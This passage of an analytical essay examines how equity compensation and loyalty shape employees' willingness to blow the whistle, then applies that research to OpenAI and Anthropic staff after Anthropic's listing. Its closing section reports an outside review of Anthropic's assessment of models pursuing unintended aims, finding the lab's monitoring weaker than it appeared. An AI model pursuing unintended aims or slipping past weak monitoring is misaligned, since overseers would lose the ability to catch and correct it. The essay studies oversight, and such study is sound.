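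Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies use options in this way. They examined 663 firms accused of misreporting between 1996 and 2011, with 784 cases among them, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). CFO reports that these firms granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar firms. Grants also fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped, according to Fortune (2017). (Fortune puts the difference from other firms at only 14%, while CFO's averages imply 54%.)

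Misreporting firms where no employee blew the whistle had granted staff options on 2.44% of their shares during the violation, compared with 1.37% at firms where one did. Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by using options to give staff a reason to stay quiet.

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". According to Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, he suggests that misreporting firms might grant more options for other reasons, such as being short of cash or using overvalued stock to pay their staff cheaply. Bergman and Jenter's theory of why companies pay in options includes the second possibility. Holderness et al. found that granting options to ordinary staff was associated with more earnings management, the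 use of accounting choices to produce the profits a company wants to report. So options may encourage employees to take part in misreporting as well as to keep quiet about it.

Sloan's alternatives explain the larger grants better than the lack of whistleblowers. Sorting could explain both, because employees who joined out of faith in the company may be slower to suspect fraud. They would then be staying silent out of optimism rather than financial calculation.

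Researchers could distinguish silent employees who know about the fraud from those who sincerely believe in the company by looking at when they cash in. Those who know should exercise their options and sell the shares as soon as the rules allow, while those who believe in the company should hold on. The date their options vest therefore matters a great deal for employees who know. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference draft, points out that Call and colleagues could not test the effect of vesting.

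The same draft sets out a case for the opposite effect, that employees with stock should want to stop a fraud before it grows. This may depend on whether they hold shares or options. Suppose reporting a fraud now would cut the share price from $30 to $20. If everyone stays quiet for three years, there is an 80% chance that the fraud comes out anyway and the price falls to $10, and a 20% chance that the price stays at $30. For an employee who can't sell until then, a share is worth $14 on average if they stay quiet and $20 if they report, so reporting is better. But an option to buy at $20 is worth $2 on average if they stay quiet and nothing if they report. Evidence that options discourage whistleblowing therefore doesn't show that shares do, at least when employees can't sell them soon.

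### Unethical acts meant to help the employer

Some employees hide misconduct even when they have no stock options at stake. In 2010 Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell studied unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their employer, which they called unethical pro-organizational behavior. They asked people whether they would, for example, exaggerate the quality of their company's products to customers or conceal damaging information from the public.

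Employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do such things only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Pendleton and Robinson similarly found that reciprocity, but not commitment, had a detectable effect on whether people held a lot of employer stock.

Umphress and her colleagues measured what people said they would do rather than what they did, and some respondents may have been unwilling to admit the worst things they would do. We also learn little about optimism from their results, because someone who agrees to conceal damaging information has to recognise that it is damaging. Very loyal employees could judge their company's faults accurately and still never tell the company or anyone outside it.

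### Committed employees who object

Strong identification with a group can also make people speak up. The psychologist Dominic Packer argued in 2008 that a group's most committed members are sometimes the most willing to criticize it, because they care most about harm to the group. Members who care less may keep quiet or leave. In later experiments, he and Alison Chasteen found that people who identified strongly with a group were more willing to disagree with its norms when they thought about how those norms harmed it. However, the participants risked much less than employees who accuse their employer of fraud.

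Packer's argument and the findings of Umphress and her colleagues are compatible if employees differ about what would help the company. An employee who is attached to the company may go along with a false statement if they think it will get the company through a bad quarter, but has strong reason to object if they think it will destroy the company. Counts of who exposed a fraud to the public can leave out internal objections, such as when Sherron Watkins took her fears for Enron to its chairman rather than to the press.

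Surveys can also miss committed critics. An engineer who cares about a plant may report a fault, see managers ignore it, and gradually stop caring. A survey taken after that would record the engineer as worried but uncommitted. Kivimäki and Kalimo found that the employees most worried about an accident were the least committed, but those employees may once have been among the most committed at the plant.

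## OpenAI and Anthropic staff: what the evidence predicts about their judgment

Staff at the leading AI companies own shares that have risen enormously in value, and they have had few chances to sell them. Many also think their industry's technology could be very dangerous. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI filed draft paperwork in June for its own listing.

No published study seems to have tested how accurately OpenAI or Anthropic staff judge their own company's prospects or safety. Any prediction about their judgment has to come from research on employees at other companies, and only indirect evidence is available to check it.

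### What Anthropic's staff own

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that they had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November.

Staff mostly hold options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive once they have worked for long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units, citing the final prospectus, the legal document that sets out the offer. At $83 a share, they come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 to exercise each option, according to Cameron (2026)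 in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Exercising them all would cost about $5 billion and lower the average per employee to about $43 million.

A typical employee has less than the average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the workforce, the median would be only a little above $10 million, or lower if some of the 2,800 have left. All these figures are before tax and include awards that employees will lose if they leave too soon.

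News reports also disagree about Anthropic's total value. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives about $1.1 trillion a day later, at a slightly higher price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives $1.6 trillion at the end of the week. Dividing each value by the share price gives the share count it implies, which shows where the reports differ.

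| Report | Company value | Share price | Shares implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fore | $1.5 trillion | $83 | 18.1 billion |
| Cameron | $1.27 trillion | $97.17 | 13.1 billion |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | $1.1 trillion | about $85 | 12.9 billion |
| Dina | $1.6 trillion | $88.30 | 18.1 billion |

According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the prospectus gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which makes the company worth $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. The higher values probably also count shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet, such as those that staff will get from their options. Adding the unissued shares MarketWatch mentions brings the total to about 16.6 billion shares and $1.4 trillion, so $1.5 trillion still looks a bit high.

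### When they can sell

Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their combined holdings from the first day of trading. MarketWatch puts that 10% at 315 million shares, so the whole group must hold about 3.15 billion. That is around 350 million more than the options and stock units, and most of the difference is probably shares that people already own outright.

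According to Fore, staff may sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. MarketWatch also lists releases of 303 to 353 million shares on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, though these may belong largely to outside investors. So staff as a group had to keep at least 90% of what they owned in the first weeks, while the price fell 16% from its first close. Their holdings in that period therefore don't show what they thought of the company.

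Before the listing, staff could sell only in tender offers, organised sales to buyers the company had chosen. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had held at least eight of these sales in five years, from which its employees had received more than $9 billion. In June it was planning another at a valuation of $730 billion. Anthropic is younger and held its first in May 2025. OpenAI's staff have therefore had more chances to diversify, but a sale every seven or eight months still gives them far less freedom than being able to sell on any weekday.

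### What the concentration costs

The formula from the first section gives the value to an employee of a dollar in one stock, compared with a dollar in a market fund. Anthropic's volatility is unknown, because its shares have traded for only about two weeks. Suppose it is 60%, which is plausible for a stock that fell 9% on its second day. For an employee with all their wealth in the stock for four years and ordinary risk aversion (g = 2), the result is

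exp(−2 × (0.36 − 0.0324) × 4/2) = 0.27

A dollar of the stock is worth about 27 cents to someone with no other savings. If they held $10 million of it, they would be as well off with $2.7 million in a market fund. The value depends heavily on risk aversion (g), and is 52 cents at g = 1 and 7 cents at g = 4.

| Share of wealth in the stock | Extra return needed, points a year | Worth of a fully diversified dollar if the extra return is zero |
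| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.6 | 99 cents |
| 25% | 16 | 92 cents |
| 55% (after selling 10% and then 35%) | 36 | 67 cents |
| 90% (after selling 10%) | 59 | 35 cents |
| 100% | 66 | 27 cents |

An employee who freely chose to keep everything in the stock would need to expect it to beat the market by about 66 points a year. Over four years, the stock would grow by a factor of almost 14, taking Anthropic from $1.1 trillion to about $15 trillion even if the market stayed flat. Apple, the most valuable company in Fore's report, is worth $5.12 trillion. Some people at AI companies may expect that much growth. Anyone who doesn't would be overinvested if they kept their whole holding once they could sell it, however good the company is.

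The formula may exaggerate the cost for employees who plan to give most of their money away. Extra money matters much less to a person as they get richer, but a charity with many donors doesn't depend much on any one of them, so a donor can take more risk than a saver. This argument is weaker if the other donors own the same stock. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth more than $110 billion at the offer price. A cause that relied on them and their staff would be as poorly diversified as the pensions of Enron employees.

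### The staff who didn't sell in early 2026

The best-known sign of optimism among Anthropic's staff comes from a tender offer early in 2026, which Bloomberg Law described in February in *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that employees sold less than the $6 billion investors had lined up, and attributes the shortfall to their optimism before an expected listing. Similarly, CNBC reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares when the company would have allowed $10.3 billion.

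An employee who kept their shares instead of selling in the tender would have more than tripled their money by November. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* that the February funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, including the new money. In May, investors valued it at $900 billion before adding another $65 billion, so each share was worth about 2.4 times as much as in February. Shortly before the listing, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each founder's 240 million shares at $14 billion, or about $58 a share, and the offer price was 42% higher than that.

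A rise in the share price doesn't show that the employees' belief was calibrated. Suppose the staff of 20 AI startups are all sure that their shares will triple, and 4 of the 20 companies do triple. Staff at those four will look far-sighted, but the same belief was wrong at the other 16. The thousands of people at Anthropic who made the same choice don't strengthen the evidence, because they all depended on one outcome. At the end of 2000, Enron's employees could also have pointed to ten years in which selling had been a mistake.

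Still, the staff may have had good information. The tender price dated from February. Drecksler reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $19 billion to more than $30 billion in about a month, and employees could probably see the business growing before the sale closed. They didn't need to be unusually optimistic about the company to decline to sell at an old price after good news. The studies of option exercises and online reviews suggest that staff elsewhere also notice this kind of recent change.

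Employees who sold nothing may have been right about the company and still overinvested. If an employee reasonably expected the shares to beat the market by 50 percentage points over the next year, then by the formula, at g = 2, they should keep about 76% of their wealth in the stock and sell the rest. Many of those who sold nothing must have had more than that in it, although someone with g = 1 could sensibly have kept everything.

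### Does confidence follow the share price?

Benartzi's work on excessive extrapolation predicts that staff will be most confident after the valuation has risen most. Few employees have seen their employer's valuation rise as much as Anthropic's. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Anthropic's revenue also grew, to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to its investor website. An employee who became more confident during that year was responding partly to real growth in the business.

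Extrapolation becomes a mistake when people expect such growth to continue. If revenue kept growing 12-fold a year for another two years, it would reach about $2.4 trillion a quarter, or nearly $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the US economy. Growth has to slow well before then, and it may have begun to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the company's registration statement, calculates that revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter and calls that a slowdown.

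A cleaner test would use days when the price moves for reasons unrelated to the company. Technology stocks fell broadly on 20 November, and Anthropic's fell with them. The fall had almost no bearing on whether a safety tool, for example, would be ready by January. If staff forecasts of such things still became more pessimistic after the fall, and more optimistic after a rally, the share price would be influencing unrelated judgments. Google's staff forecasts moved with its stock in this way, though the effect lasted only a day.

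### Would staff rate their own lab as safer?

Familiarity bias predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic staff would each rate their own company as safer than the other, even if the two were equally safe. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a serious accident next year, and staff at both put their own company's chance at 1% and the other's at 3%. If a survey asked only about "leading AI companies", the average answer would be 2%, and everyone would appear to have judged the risk perfectly. Researchers would have to ask about each company separately to find the bias.

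Different answers from the two staffs wouldn't prove familiarity bias either. People who can choose between AI companies may join the one they already think is safer, just as people who already believe in a startup choose to work there. Surveying applicants before and after hiring would separate this sorting from persuasion, as it would at startups.

Employees see failures that their company never publishes, so an accurate insider might worry more about their own lab than about a rival whose failures they haven't seen. If staff consistently rate their own lab as safer, either it is safer or something outweighs what they know about its failures.

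### Loyalty to a company or to a mission

Cohen's comparison of single-business firms and conglomerates predicts that loyalty will matter most at companies devoted to one purpose. Anthropic fits that description well. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind's staff do similar work, but the shares of its parent company, Alphabet, also depend on search and advertising. Loyalty should therefore lead Anthropic's staff to keep a larger proportion of their shares than DeepMind's staff do, once everyone is free to sell.

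As in Cohen's data, though, optimism about the business (here, AI) could produce the same gap without any loyalty.

Loyalty to the mission might even lead staff to hold less of their company's stock. Kanchwala relays a report in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from AI safety, and Fore says the company has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Someone who joined for the mission could sell the shares and give the proceeds to independent safety research, or publicly criticise the company if they thought it had abandoned its purpose. So loyalty predicts large holdings only among staff who equate supporting the mission with owning the company's stock.

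### Shares that nobody gets round to selling

A lot of stock will probably stay unsold long after the lock-up ends because of inertia, as matched stock did at the companies that Choi and colleagues studied. The fact that it is unsold will therefore reveal little about what its owners think.

Inertia may be weaker here because the sums are so large. At two of those companies, employees with bigger balances sold more, and someone with $10 million in one stock will hear from many financial advisers. But sales will also be hard to interpret, since an employee may sell to buy a house or pay tax while remaining just as confident in the company. A better measure would be to ask staff how much of the stock they would buy today if they had the same wealth in cash.

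### Three judgments that are easy to confuse

Optimism about an AI company can mean at least three things: expecting the company to succeed, thinking its conduct is safe, or thinking AI in general isn't very dangerous. An employee can be optimistic in one way and pessimistic in another. Research on retirement plans mostly concerns the first kind of optimism, while the nuclear studies are closer to the other two.

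Success and danger may go together, because powerful AI would increase both. Suppose an Anthropic employee thinks there is a 60% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful within ten years, and an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance. They agree about everything else. Both believe that if AI becomes that powerful, Anthropic's shares will be worth five times today's price on average and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If it doesn't, they believe the shares will be worth half today's price and there is no such danger.

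| | Chance of extremely powerful AI | Average future value of a $1 share | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | 60% | $3.20 | 6% |
| Outsider | 20% | $1.40 | 2% |

The employee values the stock more than twice as highly and is three times as worried. We can't call this employee complacent, even if the 60% proves much too high. A complacent employee would give too low a chance of catastrophe *if* AI becomes that powerful, or would exempt their own company from a danger they see at every other company. Researchers would therefore miss complacency if they asked only for an overall chance of catastrophe.

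Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the core of its business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a document written to sell shares is weak evidence of what engineers believe, and companies' lawyers have their own reasons to describe risks blandly.

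Staff have a financial reason to think well of their own lab's safety. If an employee has $10 million in the stock and a safety problem would cut the price by 30%, admitting the problem means expecting to lose $3 million. Being wrong does the employee very little harm, so Akerlof and Dickens's theory suggests that people in this position will deny the danger. It also suggests that they can freely admit that AI is dangerous in general, as long as the danger comes mainly from somebody else.

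These judgments matter for Anthropic's governance as well as for the employees' own savings. Anthropic set up a trust to choose most of its directors, and the trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The company is also issuing staff a special class of shares that have no financial value but carry votes on certain limited matters. The founders and employees have most of their wealth in the stock, and Mowshowitz concludes that together they can overrule the trust.

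### What surveys and staff letters reveal

Existing surveys can't test most of these predictions. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent questions to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at OpenAI and several research groups outside industry. The median answer among the 44 who replied was a 30% chance that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Some people inside and close to these companies clearly weren't complacent about AI in general. But Bensinger had chosen people who worked on its risks, and he didn't ask how safe they thought their own employer was.

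Open letters are better evidence of what staff will say when speaking up might harm them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

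They had reason to be careful. The month before, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher refused anyway and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares and wouldn't, and it released former employees from the promise.

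This is a more direct way to buy silence than the option grants that Call and colleagues studied, because the employee would lose the shares for criticizing the company, whether or not the criticism affected the share price. While the terms were in force, a former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have been protecting several million dollars. A company's staff will also become more confident on average if the most worried people leave.

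In July 2026, a much larger group, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately pace automated AI development. This counts against the idea that wealthy staff can't see danger in AI. But the signatories were a minority. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff.

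The letter also asked for something that wouldn't put one company at a disadvantage. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will do the rest of what the letter's supporters want only if the whole industry does. An employee could sign because they think AI is very dangerous and still believe that their own lab handles it better than anyone else. Signing also needn't hurt the value of their shares much, since a slowdown that binds every company may protect those already ahead. The letter is therefore good evidence of how staff view AI in general, but not of how they judge their own employer.

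### Pledges by the founders

The founders' pledges don't remove their reason to hope that the share price rises, so money could still influence their judgment. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding. If the founders keep them, each will still have about $4 billion at the offer price. A founder may also want to have more to give away.

The pledges also don't show whether the founders think the stock is overpriced, because someone can promise 80% of a holding at any price. Their sales aren't much more informative. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for $280 million, which was only 1.4% of their holding. Someone with that much cash can afford to leave the rest in one company without being especially confident in it.

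### An outside check on Anthropic's safety

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, provided the closest thing to a test of insiders' judgment about safety. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

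However, METR agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

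Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with more confidence than its evidence supported. We would expect this if people inside a company were too optimistic about its safety, but this is only one report, and it was written on the company's behalf. Employees who knew about the unpublished examples may have been as doubtful as METR. To find out, someone would have to ask them privately, before an outside team tested their safeguards, how likely those safeguards were to fail.

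METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold indefinitely. If the risk was low because the models couldn't do much harm, it will rise as the models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too. An employee who remembers only that outsiders agreed with the company could be just as confident about a much more capable model.
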